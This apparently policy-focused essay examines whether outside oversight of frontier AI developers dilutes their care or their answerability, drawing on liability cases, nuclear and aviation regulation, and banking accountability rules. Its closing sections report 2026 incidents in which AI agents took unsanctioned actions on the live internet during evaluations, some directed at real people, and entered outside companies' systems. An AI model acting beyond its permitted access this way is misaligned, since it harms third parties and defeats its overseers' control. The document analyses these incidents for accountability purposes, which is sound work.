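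| | Is the capability low? | Do the safeguards hold? | Should the panel release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept both claims, so the panel releases the model, although two of its three members think it should not. If the panel voted only on release, it would refuse, but it could not tell the developer why. It could not say that the capability was too high or that the safeguards were weak, because most members reject each of those reasons. A panel that has to justify its decisions to a forum may therefore do better to vote on the reasons and accept the decision that follows from them.

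The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that the problem is general. If a voting rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts the members equally and settles every claim in the same way, it cannot guarantee that the group's judgments on connected claims will be both complete and consistent. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

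Now suppose the released model helps someone cause an epidemic, because its capability was high and its safeguards were weak. Ames was wrong about both claims. Bell was wrong only about the capability and Cole only about the safeguards, and both opposed the release. If each of them judged the evidence reasonably and followed the rules, it may be unfair to blame any of them for the epidemic.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that the panel itself can be responsible. They say a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge those options, and has enough control to choose between them. The panel meets all three conditions. List and Pettit also give a practical reason for holding groups responsible. If only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their organizations so that nobody was ever to blame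 for serious harm.

Pettit had earlier used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the company. But a judge threw out manslaughter charges against senior employees, partly because communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the employees had known about earlier sailings with the doors open.

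In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think that philosophers who find nobody responsible in such cases often do so too quickly. In another paper, they distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Bell, for example, might be responsible for the panel's finding on capability, and Cole for its finding on the safeguards, without either being responsible for the whole release.

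The panel looks to me more like a case of fragmentation than a true void. Bell and Cole could see from the votes that most of the panel opposed release, and they could have asked for more tests or another discussion. If the rules didn't allow that, whoever wrote them should have considered that the voting procedure could produce a result most members opposed. Philosophers use the same reasoning about drunk drivers, who may have no control at the moment of a crash but are responsible because they chose to drink. The search for someone responsible can still fail if the people who wrote the rules are long dead or could not have foreseen the problem, but an investigator should look for them before blaming only the panel.

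Thompson's worry about group blame applies here. If the public accepts that "the panel" was at fault, Ames may never have to explain why he overlooked an obvious flaw in the safeguards. List and Pettit can answer that blaming the group doesn't reduce the blame its members deserve, just as a second gunman doesn't reduce the guilt of the first. But investigators have limited time and may stop once they have found the panel at fault.

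*Collective Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes older objections to group responsibility. Some critics doubt that groups can be moral agents, and others think it unfair to hold people responsible for what their group did. Fairness is a difficulty for the panel because dismissing all three members would punish Bell and Cole for a release they opposed, and a fine on a public panel would fall on taxpayers. It might be better to make the panel explain itself publicly, publish each member's votes and change its procedure.

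### Two kinds of dilution

Critics who say that oversight dilutes responsibility may be worried about the effort people make before a failure or about what happens after it. *Dilution of care* occurs when one party puts less effort into safety because another party is also checking. *Dilution of answerability* occurs when people can no longer tell who must answer for a failure because several parties had a part in it.

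A developer can become less careful even though it is still clear who must answer for its failures. Suppose a developer has 40 people testing whether its models could help to make biological weapons. When a public institute starts running similar tests, the developer lays off 20 of the testers, and the remaining staff miss a fault. The law still requires a named executive to certify the tests and explain any failure to a regulator, so she will have to explain both the missed fault and the job cuts.

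The case would be different if the developer had moved the 20 testers to work on a danger that the institute doesn't examine. The developer's total safety effort would not have fallen, and the testers, like Parfit's unneeded fifth rescuer, might do more good elsewhere.

Answerability can also be lost when everyone is careful. Suppose the developer keeps all 40 testers, an auditor spends months on the company's records and the institute runs every test it knows, but all three miss the same fault. Afterwards the developer points out that the institute raised no objection, the auditor says its contract covered only the records, and the institute says it only gave advice. Some of them may not deserve any blame, but a legislature that wants an explanation for the release can't tell who has a duty to give one.

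Investigators would need different evidence for each kind of dilution. To find dilution of care, they would compare how much a developer tests with and without an overseer, allowing for other reasons its testing might have changed. To find dilution of answerability, they would ask whether a particular person or organization had to explain a failure, to whom, and with what possible consequences. Neither a large testing budget nor a long list of organizations that had checked the model would show whether anyone had to give that explanation.

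## Whether outside oversight makes developers less careful or less answerable

The fear that public oversight dilutes a developer's care rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Developers take care partly because they expect to bear the cost and blame if their models do harm.
2. A public check shifts some of that cost or blame to someone else.
3. Developers therefore take less care.
4. The public check does not make up for the care they stop taking.

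If all four are true, the public is less safe with the check than without it. Someone could accept that developers relax and still want a public evaluator, because it might catch more flaws than they miss by relaxing.

### What makes a developer careful

In California, people and companies generally have to pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill on AI auditors, explains that this rule compensates victims and gives everyone a reason to be careful.

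Liability gives a company too little incentive to take precautions when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so it would save only $500 million on average, less than the precaution costs. In general, a precaution that lowers the probability of a harm *H* by *p* is worth *pH* to society, but only *pA* to a company whose assets *A* are smaller than *H*. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Compulsory insurance would help if insurers checked their customers' precautions, but no insurer would cover $500 billion.

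The dilution argument is therefore weaker for the largest catastrophes. For these, liability motivates only a fraction of the care that society needs (a tenth, in the example), so oversight can reduce that care only a little but could add much more. The argument applies better to harms that a developer could pay for in full, such as an agent wiping one hospital's records.

Developers also have reasons for care that don't depend on courts. Customers may leave after an accident, and many employees joined because they worry about AI. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to. Government review might not weaken an engineer's conscience, but it could make a company worry less about its reputation if the company expects the public to blame the government instead.

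### Whether approval protects a company from lawsuits

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. His doctor had inflated it past its rated pressure and used it on a type of blockage that the label warned against. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law, claiming that the design and label were defective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, through a process that takes the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application.

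In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the approval barred these claims. In 1976, Congress had prohibited states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court decided that a successful lawsuit under state law would impose such a requirement. States may still let patients sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal rules, but the Court declined to decide whether the Riegels had made such a claim.

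The protection from lawsuits depends on how thorough the review was. Most new devices in the riskiest class reach the market through a shorter review, in which the manufacturer shows only that the device is equivalent to an older one. The FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way in 2005 and gave full approval to 32. The Court had earlier ruled that the shorter review does not block lawsuits, because it examines similarity and not safety.

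A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected the antinausea drug Phenergan into her vein and it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found its warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million. The Court upheld the verdict. The rule Congress wrote for devices did not cover drugs, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. There had been at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. The Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times".

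Official approval shifts liability only if the legislature wants it to. The two cases suggest that this is more justified when a company needs the agency's consent to make its product safer. Medtronic could not change its catheter's design in ways that affected safety unless the FDA agreed, whereas Wyeth could act on what it learned. A frontier developer is usually in Wyeth's position, since it changes its models often and hears about many faults before any agency does. A law that protected an approved model from lawsuits would remove the pressure of liability just when the developer was learning the most about the model. If an agency forbade a developer to alter an approved model, the developer would have a better claim to Medtronic's protection.

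The Court decided who should pay, but neither ruling shows whether FDA oversight had made Medtronic or Wyeth less careful, and the dilution argument depends on both questions.

Congress protected the nuclear industry more directly. Manufacturers and utilities had warned that they would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's operator bought $60 million of private insurance, which was all that insurers would offer, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody would owe anything beyond that $560 million. A government study published the same year had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the limit.

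Congress has since moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Each large reactor now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

It is hard to tell whether the limit on liability made nuclear operators careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limit, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. The owner therefore had a strong reason to prevent such an accident regardless of its liability to the neighbors. An AI developer may lack such a reason, because a model that helps someone attack a water company doesn't damage the developer's own computers.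 So a limit on liability could weaken a developer's care more than a nuclear operator's.

### The liability shield that California dropped

In March 2025, California considered much broader protection from lawsuits for AI. The Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have let private organizations designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Because certification would have been voluntary, companies would have needed a reason to seek it, and the bill offered a lower risk of lawsuits as an incentive to meet high standards.

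The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis described the bill's liability shield as near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The bill would have penalized only the certifier, which could lose its designation. Because the shield covered everything short of intentional misconduct, a company that used certified software would also have been better off not looking for dangers. The example includes both kinds of dilution, since the companies have less reason to be careful and the family has nobody to hold to account.

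Legislators then weakened the protection in stages. The table draws on the signed text and on two analyses of earlier versions, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
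| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but other evidence can overcome this |
| June 2026 | No protection listed for audited developers |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The final wording, which GovBuddy reproduces, resembles the judge's instruction in Levine's case that the jury could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may count an audit in a company's favor. Courts may have to decide fairly soon, because the governor has ordered the state to publish its criteria for designated auditors by May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline.

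Some companies fear the clause will work against them. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that companies might feel forced to buy audits as a defense. It asked legislators to bar courts from treating the lack of an audit as proof of negligence. The signed law has no such rule, though it says that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. If the trade group is right, the clause will lead to more checking, whereas the dilution argument predicts less.

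Testing by UK AISI or CAISI gives a developer no legal immunity, so it could shift only public blame. After an accident, a company could point out that a government laboratory had tested its model, and voters might well blame the minister.

### Bystanders and volunteers

People may also relax simply because someone else could act, even when what they would have to pay stays the same. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students at New York University talk over an intercom, each alone in a room. Each student believed that one, two or five other people were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. So did 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others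 were.

These percentages are for individual bystanders, but a victim needs only one of them to help. If two real bystanders had each acted independently with a probability of 62%, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.38², or 86%. With five bystanders at 31% each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Each person was half as likely to act in the larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help would have hardly changed.

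Later research supports both points. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues reported that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of 219 public conflicts caught on security cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and that victims were more likely to get help when more people were around.

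Unlike these bystanders, developers have months to act, pay people to look for flaws, and have publicly committed to looking for them. Individual engineers are more like the bystanders, since they may notice something odd in a test log and assume that a colleague or the government's testers will deal with it.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 how people can fail to act through calculation alone. In his "volunteer's dilemma", *N* people each gain a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount *c*. Suppose several AI testers notice the same fault in a tool they all use. Each would spend a day reporting it if nobody else would, but would prefer someone else to do it.

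A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who waits can expect *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), where *q* is the probability that each of the others stays idle. The two are equal when *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and nobody then gains by changing their behavior. At that value of *q*, the chance that all *N* people stay idle is (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, each of two people acts with a probability of 90%, and nobody acts 1% of the time. With ten people, each acts only about 23% of the time, and nobody acts about 7.7% of the time. Unlike in the calculation from Darley and Latané's figures, adding people here makes it more likely that nobody acts, although that probability never exceeds *c*/*b*, or 10%.

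The result depends on strict assumptions: everyone has the same burden and benefit and knows it, they all choose at the same time without talking, they follow the same strategy, and a single volunteer is enough. But a developer and a public institute can talk to each other, and the developer usually has more to lose from a flaw in its own model. The game also has solutions in which one person always acts and the others rely on that, so the failure never happens. The game fits best where several organizations could do the same small job and none knows what the others are doing.

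### Double checks and extra guards

Some evidence about professionals with clear duties comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a dangerous medicine before a patient receives it. A 2012 review by Zayed Alsulami and colleagues found only one randomized trial, in which double-checking reduced errors by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. But a larger 2020 review of 13 studies, by Alain Koyama and colleagues, found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking.

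A second check is often not independent of the first. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital that required independent double checks for many medicines. In their 2021 study, only about 1% of the doses that needed an independent check got one. For more than 90%, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had just calculated. These checks did not clearly reduce errors compared with a single check.

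An outside evaluator of AI can make the same mistake if it starts from the developer's own report and confirms what is in it. It can avoid this by running its own tests before reading the developer's results. This takes more time and repeats some work, but otherwise the evaluator may learn only that the numbers in the report match the developer's records.

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways in which adding guards may fail to make a nuclear site more secure. The guards may shirk because they rely on one another. Managers who feel better protected may take larger risks elsewhere. An extra guard can also be disloyal and help a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance of having at least one disloyal guard is about 10% with ten guards and 39% with fifty.

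The danger from insiders applies directly to AI. Every organization that holds a copy of an unreleased model is another place someone could steal it from, so a tenth evaluator has to find enough new flaws to justify the added risk. Several evaluators could share one secure facility, which would add people but not copies. Sagan's point about managers is more speculative for AI, but a developer might release a model sooner, or with weaker filters, because it believes government testers would have caught any serious flaw.

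### How much an evaluator has to catch

Even if a developer becomes less careful, the outside check may catch enough flaws to compensate. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the developer, working alone, misses 10. If an independent evaluator then misses 40% of those 10, 4 flaws remain.

Suppose the developer takes less care because it expects the evaluator to check its work, and misses 30. The evaluator still misses 40% of these, which leaves 12. The public is worse off than it was with a careful developer and no evaluator. The table shows intermediate cases and adds a weaker evaluator, which misses 70%. All the numbers are invented.

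| Flaws the developer misses | Left by an evaluator that misses 40% | Left by an evaluator that misses 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 12 | 21 |

With the better evaluator, the break-even point is 25 missed flaws, since 40% of 25 is the original 10. The developer would have to miss two and a half times as many flaws as before to cancel out the evaluator's benefit, and more than that for the evaluator to do net harm. With the weaker evaluator, the break-even point is only a little over 14. A poor evaluator is therefore dangerous, and its own test results would not reveal the danger because it still finds flaws every time.

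The example assumes that the evaluator works equally well on every flaw. A developer that cuts back will probably miss some easy flaws, which an outsider would also catch easily. If the evaluator caught 90% of the 20 extra flaws, 2 of them would get through, for a total of 6 remaining flaws. But an institute with three weeks and a fixed staff might spend so long on the easy flaws that it never reached the hard ones.

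How much the developer's and evaluator's missed flaws overlap matters more than how many each misses. Suppose a careful developer misses 10 flaws, and the evaluator, using the same tests, can't detect 9 of them. Even if the evaluator catches the tenth, the second examination has cost money and removed only one flaw. If the developer then became less careful and missed one more flaw that the evaluator also couldn't detect, 10 would remain, as many as if a careful developer had worked without an evaluator.

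This makes it risky for the developer and the institute to settle on one set of tests, although a shared set would make developers easier to compare. An institute could use the shared tests for comparison and spend the rest of its time on attacks the developer has not tried, including some based on classified information.

### How oversight can make a developer more careful

An overseer can add to a developer's burden as well as take over part of it, as the dilution argument describes. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a test, but skipping it creates a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $60 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so a company that cares only about money would skip the test.

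Suppose an inspector has a 30% chance of discovering the omission, which would force the company to delay a release at a cost of $20 million. This adds $6 million to the expected loss from skipping the test, bringing it to $9 million, so the company runs the test. If the inspector's involvement also halved what the company paid after an accident, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, which is still enough to make the company run the test.

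If the company expects an inspection to bring no delay, penalty or bad publicity, the $6 million drops out of the calculation. If the inspection also lets the company escape half the blame for an accident, its expected loss falls to $1.5 million and it has less reason to be careful than before. So the argument is most convincing against weak overseers, such as an institute that can't publish its findings or order a repair. CAISI has been close to that position since June 2026.

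There is good evidence that inspections with consequences improve safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces that California had chosen at random for safety inspections. In 2012 they reported that injuries at these workplaces fell 9.4% relative to similar uninspected ones, and that the cost of injuries fell 26%. They found no loss of jobs. In Gujarat, industrial plants also polluted less once their auditors had reason to report honestly. In both places officials could punish violations, and everyone agreed on what counted as an injury or as soot pollution. Testers of frontier models mostly can't punish anyone, and they have no equally settled measure of danger.

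Expecting to have to explain a decision does not always improve judgment. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in 1999 and found that people thought more carefully if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know and who cared about how they reached their decision. People who knew what the audience wanted tended simply to agree with it. A developer that knows exactly which benchmark an institute will run may likewise prepare for that benchmark and neglect the danger it is meant to measure.

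### Whether anyone can be made to answer

Outside oversight can make it harder to say who must answer for a failure. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators had to work out what Boeing's staff knew, what the Federal Aviation Administration knew, and who should have told whom. The *Riegel* ruling left the patient's family unable to make Medtronic defend its design in court, and Americans can rarely sue a federal agency over its judgment in approving a product.

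If nobody outside the company has examined a model, there may be no independent evidence for holding the developer responsible. The developer chooses the tests, keeps the records and decides which to publish. A regulator who asks afterwards whether a danger was foreseeable would have to rely on the company's account. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

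Levine's lawsuit shows how useful an outside record can be. Wyeth used FDA oversight as a defense, arguing that federal rules had prevented it from giving a stronger warning. The FDA had reviewed the label over several decades, and the correspondence from that review helped defeat the defense. The trial court read it and found no evidence that Wyeth had seriously tried to strengthen the warning or that the agency had forbidden it to.

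The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the booking program that American Airlines had extended to other airlines. In the 1980s, an audit found that the program listed American's own flights first in every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president did not deny this and argued that the advantage was the reason for building the system. Regulators later restricted the practice. Passengers who saw only the search results would have struggled to prove the bias.

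A record helps make a developer answerable only if someone who can demand answers sees it. California's registration law permits a confidential report that goes to the developer alone. Such a report may help the developer's engineers, but it does little for answerability unless a court or legislature later obtains it.

### Evidence from AI developers

No published study has measured whether frontier developers test less because a government institute also tests. The closest evidence is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. The British and American institutes were already testing OpenAI's models by then, so the timing is consistent with the company taking less care because others were also testing. But the people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition, and OpenAI said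 that it had made its testing more efficient.

The events of 2026 fit the opposite theory about equally well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and agreed to let in more outside evaluators. Care and oversight increased together, probably because the same incidents caused both. UK AISI found vulnerabilities that the developers had missed, but this does not show whether the developers would have looked harder without outside testing.

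A better test would compare the same company's effort on different dangers. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If developers relax when the government is checking, their effort on those dangers should have grown more slowly since 2024 than their effort on dangers that no institute examines. The comparison would have to account for institutes choosing the dangers that worry everyone most, because that worry would also increase developers' effort.

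Outsiders can't make this comparison yet. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but not how many of their own staff worked on each danger or for how long. A state could collect those staffing figures confidentially each year and publish only the trend. Developers might inflate the figures to look careful, so an auditor would need to check a sample against payroll and computing records.

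## Assigning each safety duty to a named holder

Legislators who worry that a new public check will dilute responsibility can write into law that everyone keeps their existing duties. Nuclear regulation has long applied this rule to the companies that run reactors.

### Prime responsibility

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes safety standards that many countries use in their own rules. The first of the ten principles in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) puts the "prime responsibility for safety" on whoever runs the facility or activity that creates the risk. A licensed company keeps this responsibility for the life of the plant and cannot delegate it, and a company that operates without a license has the same responsibility. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have safety duties, but these do not replace the operator's.

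Before building or starting a plant, the operator must satisfy the regulator that its safety measures are adequate. The regulator makes that decision, but the operator still has to train the staff, write the procedures and verify the quality of the equipment. It must also reassess the plant's safety as parts age or experience reveals new problems. If a type of valve that the regulator accepted ten years ago begins to stick, the operator is still responsible for finding and fixing the fault. The regulator is accountable for its own failures, such as a careless inspection.

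The operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was penalized even though the regulator had also made a mistake. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February, a decision its inspector general later criticized. The operator, FirstEnergy, still paid a $5.45 million fine, and then another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the regulator. Juries convicted two of its former engineers.

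Several organizations may run the same AI model, whereas a reactor has one operator. The IAEA's wording still works here because it gives the duty to whoever is responsible for each activity. A developer would have prime responsibility for the safety of training and releasing a model, and an institute that tested the model on its own computers would have prime responsibility for the safety of the test. The IAEA also says that a branch of government running a hazardous activity must be independent of the branches that regulate it. Public AI institutes now run some hazardous tests but have no independent regulator.

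### The Senior Managers Regime

Prime responsibility falls on an organization, so individuals within it can still avoid accountability. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had done so after the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regulator had fined only one executive over the collapse of HBOS, one of the country's largest banks. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

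Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), run the regime for banks. It works as follows:

1. A regulator must approve people before they take senior posts, such as chief executive or head of risk.
2. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that the regulators can spot gaps.
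3. If the bank breaks a rule, a regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area. It must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

Parliament's original law required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but a second law moved the burden of proof to the regulators in May 2016, two months after the regime began. The test depends on what the manager knew or should have known at the time. In the earlier example of an AI agent that wiped a hospital's records, the head of security who skipped a network inspection to catch a flight would probably fail the test, but she would pass if she had sent a competent deputy who then overlooked the open connection.

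In April 2018, the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them could not reach their accounts. The PRA found that Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had relied on the sister company's assurances without doing enough to check that it was ready. It fined him £81,620 in 2023, five years after the move. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. The case shows that a manager who hands work to a contractor can still be held responsible for supervising it.

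In a 2020 review, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behavior. This is weak evidence, because firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. By early 2021, the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers and fined one. So few penalties could mean that managers had become more careful or that the FCA struggled to prove its cases. The regime also produces a lot of paperwork, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes to halve the burden.

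### Executives and officials

A frontier developer could have similar statements. One executive might be responsible for containing models during tests, including tests by contractors, and another for telling outsiders when containment fails. The European code of practice already asks its signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risks within the company, but under the AI Act the company pays the fines. The British regime also can't penalize anyone unless a rule has been broken, and American federal law sets few rules for frontier developers. A state could start with the safety framework that a developer must already publish and follow, and require a named executive for each promise in it.

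Officials who approve models could also have statements of responsibilities. In 2016 the FCA and the Bank of England published such statements for their own senior staff, though no outside regulator enforces them. In January 2019, London Capital & Finance, an investment company under the FCA's supervision, collapsed owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, investigated the FCA's handling of the company and held several FCA executives responsible by name for failings, including Andrew Bailey, the chief executive at the time. Bailey had asked her not to hold individuals responsible in this way. He told members of Parliament he worried that people would confuse responsibility with personal blame.

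Bailey had a point, because a named person can easily be made a scapegoat. A developer could make its head of safety responsible for every release but give them no power to prevent one. The remedy is for the statement to assign responsibility to whoever has the power to decide. If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, the chief executive should answer for the release and the head of safety for the quality of the advice.

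Named officials may also become too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous model could lose her career, but few people will blame her if a hospital suffers an attack that a delayed model would have helped to prevent. She therefore has a reason to keep asking for more tests. It would help to hold her accountable for late decisions as well as bad ones, and to judge her on what she knew when she decided. Neither would remove the imbalance completely, because the press seldom covers a delay the way it would cover an epidemic.

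The most damaging effect of making executives personally liable for fines may be that they become less candid, since they have even more reason than their companies to avoid recording doubts. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades.

### Why air-accident investigators do not regulate

In May 1935, an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and several others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce investigated, although it also wrote the safety rules and ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. It put most of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee then blamed the bureau and its navigation equipment.

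Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but two years later President Roosevelt moved its work into an agency that also regulated airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. An investigator may have to conclude that the regulator approved a bad design or ignored a warning, which is hard if the regulator is a colleague or superior.

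The NTSB is independent of the regulator, the FAA, but it can only recommend repairs, not compel them. In 1972, a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA made an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering repairs, and in 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Today the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, so there is now a record when officials reject the board's advice.

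Federal law also bars lawyers from using any part of the board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages. The board investigates to prevent future accidents, and what it calls a probable cause differs from legal fault. If juries could read its conclusions, they might treat them as a verdict, and airlines and manufacturers would dispute the wording. Victims can still use the investigators' factual reports, which the board's rules allow in court. Investigators can also testify about what they found but can't give opinions on the cause. Airlines and manufacturers may lend technical experts to an investigation, but they can't send lawyers to represent them.

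Pilots can report mistakes that did not cause an accident to NASA instead of the FAA. The FAA offered them immunity for such reports in 1975, but many did not trust an agency that could take away their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

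These rules make it easier to learn from mistakes but harder to assign blame. People are more likely to admit a mistake when the admission can't ruin them, but a victim may need that admission to show who was at fault. In aviation, the rules protect investigators' conclusions and honest reports of small errors, while other bodies handle compensation and penalties for deliberate violations.

AI investigators may need to offer less protection in exchange for cooperation. An agent's actions leave a detailed log whether or not anyone cooperates, so a developer should not get protection for handing it over. Investigators depend on candor mostly for information about people, such as why somebody left a connection open or who had raised concerns about it.

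### UK AISI's July test

In July 2026, UK AISI compared seven models on simulated computer networks over 122 runs. In ten runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a person targeted by the most serious attempt recognized it and refused to cooperate.

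UK AISI configured the test. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI (2026) reported that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and nobody had the task of watching the runs as they happened. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The developers could not help, since OpenAI did not hear about the incident until 3 August.

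Under the nuclear principle, UK AISI would have had prime responsibility because it operated the test, and it came close to accepting that responsibility in its report. The institute wrote that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It worked with GitHub, the software-sharing platform the agents had used, to notify people there, and it contacted others who were affected. It also planned a review by METR. But, much as a developer might, UK AISI chose its own reviewer and was still discussing the review's scope when it published the report.

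### The tests involving Irregular

The private contractor Irregular builds hacking exercises for rival developers. During these exercises, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet and entered the systems of outside companies. Irregular's spokesperson attributed the Meta case to the same fault in its test environment as the other two, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*, so one contractor's mistake affected three competitors.

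Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models' instructions ruled out internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the open connection, while OpenAI blames a misconfigured environment. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left access on unintentionally, and it promises to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. None of the accounts identifies who was supposed to check that the connection was closed.

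Anthropic acknowledges that either party could have caught the problem. It would be good to give each organization its own task. Irregular's test manager could close the network and sign a record of having done so, and the developer's test manager could then try to reach the internet from inside and sign the result. If an agent later reached the internet, an investigator would know which two people to ask.

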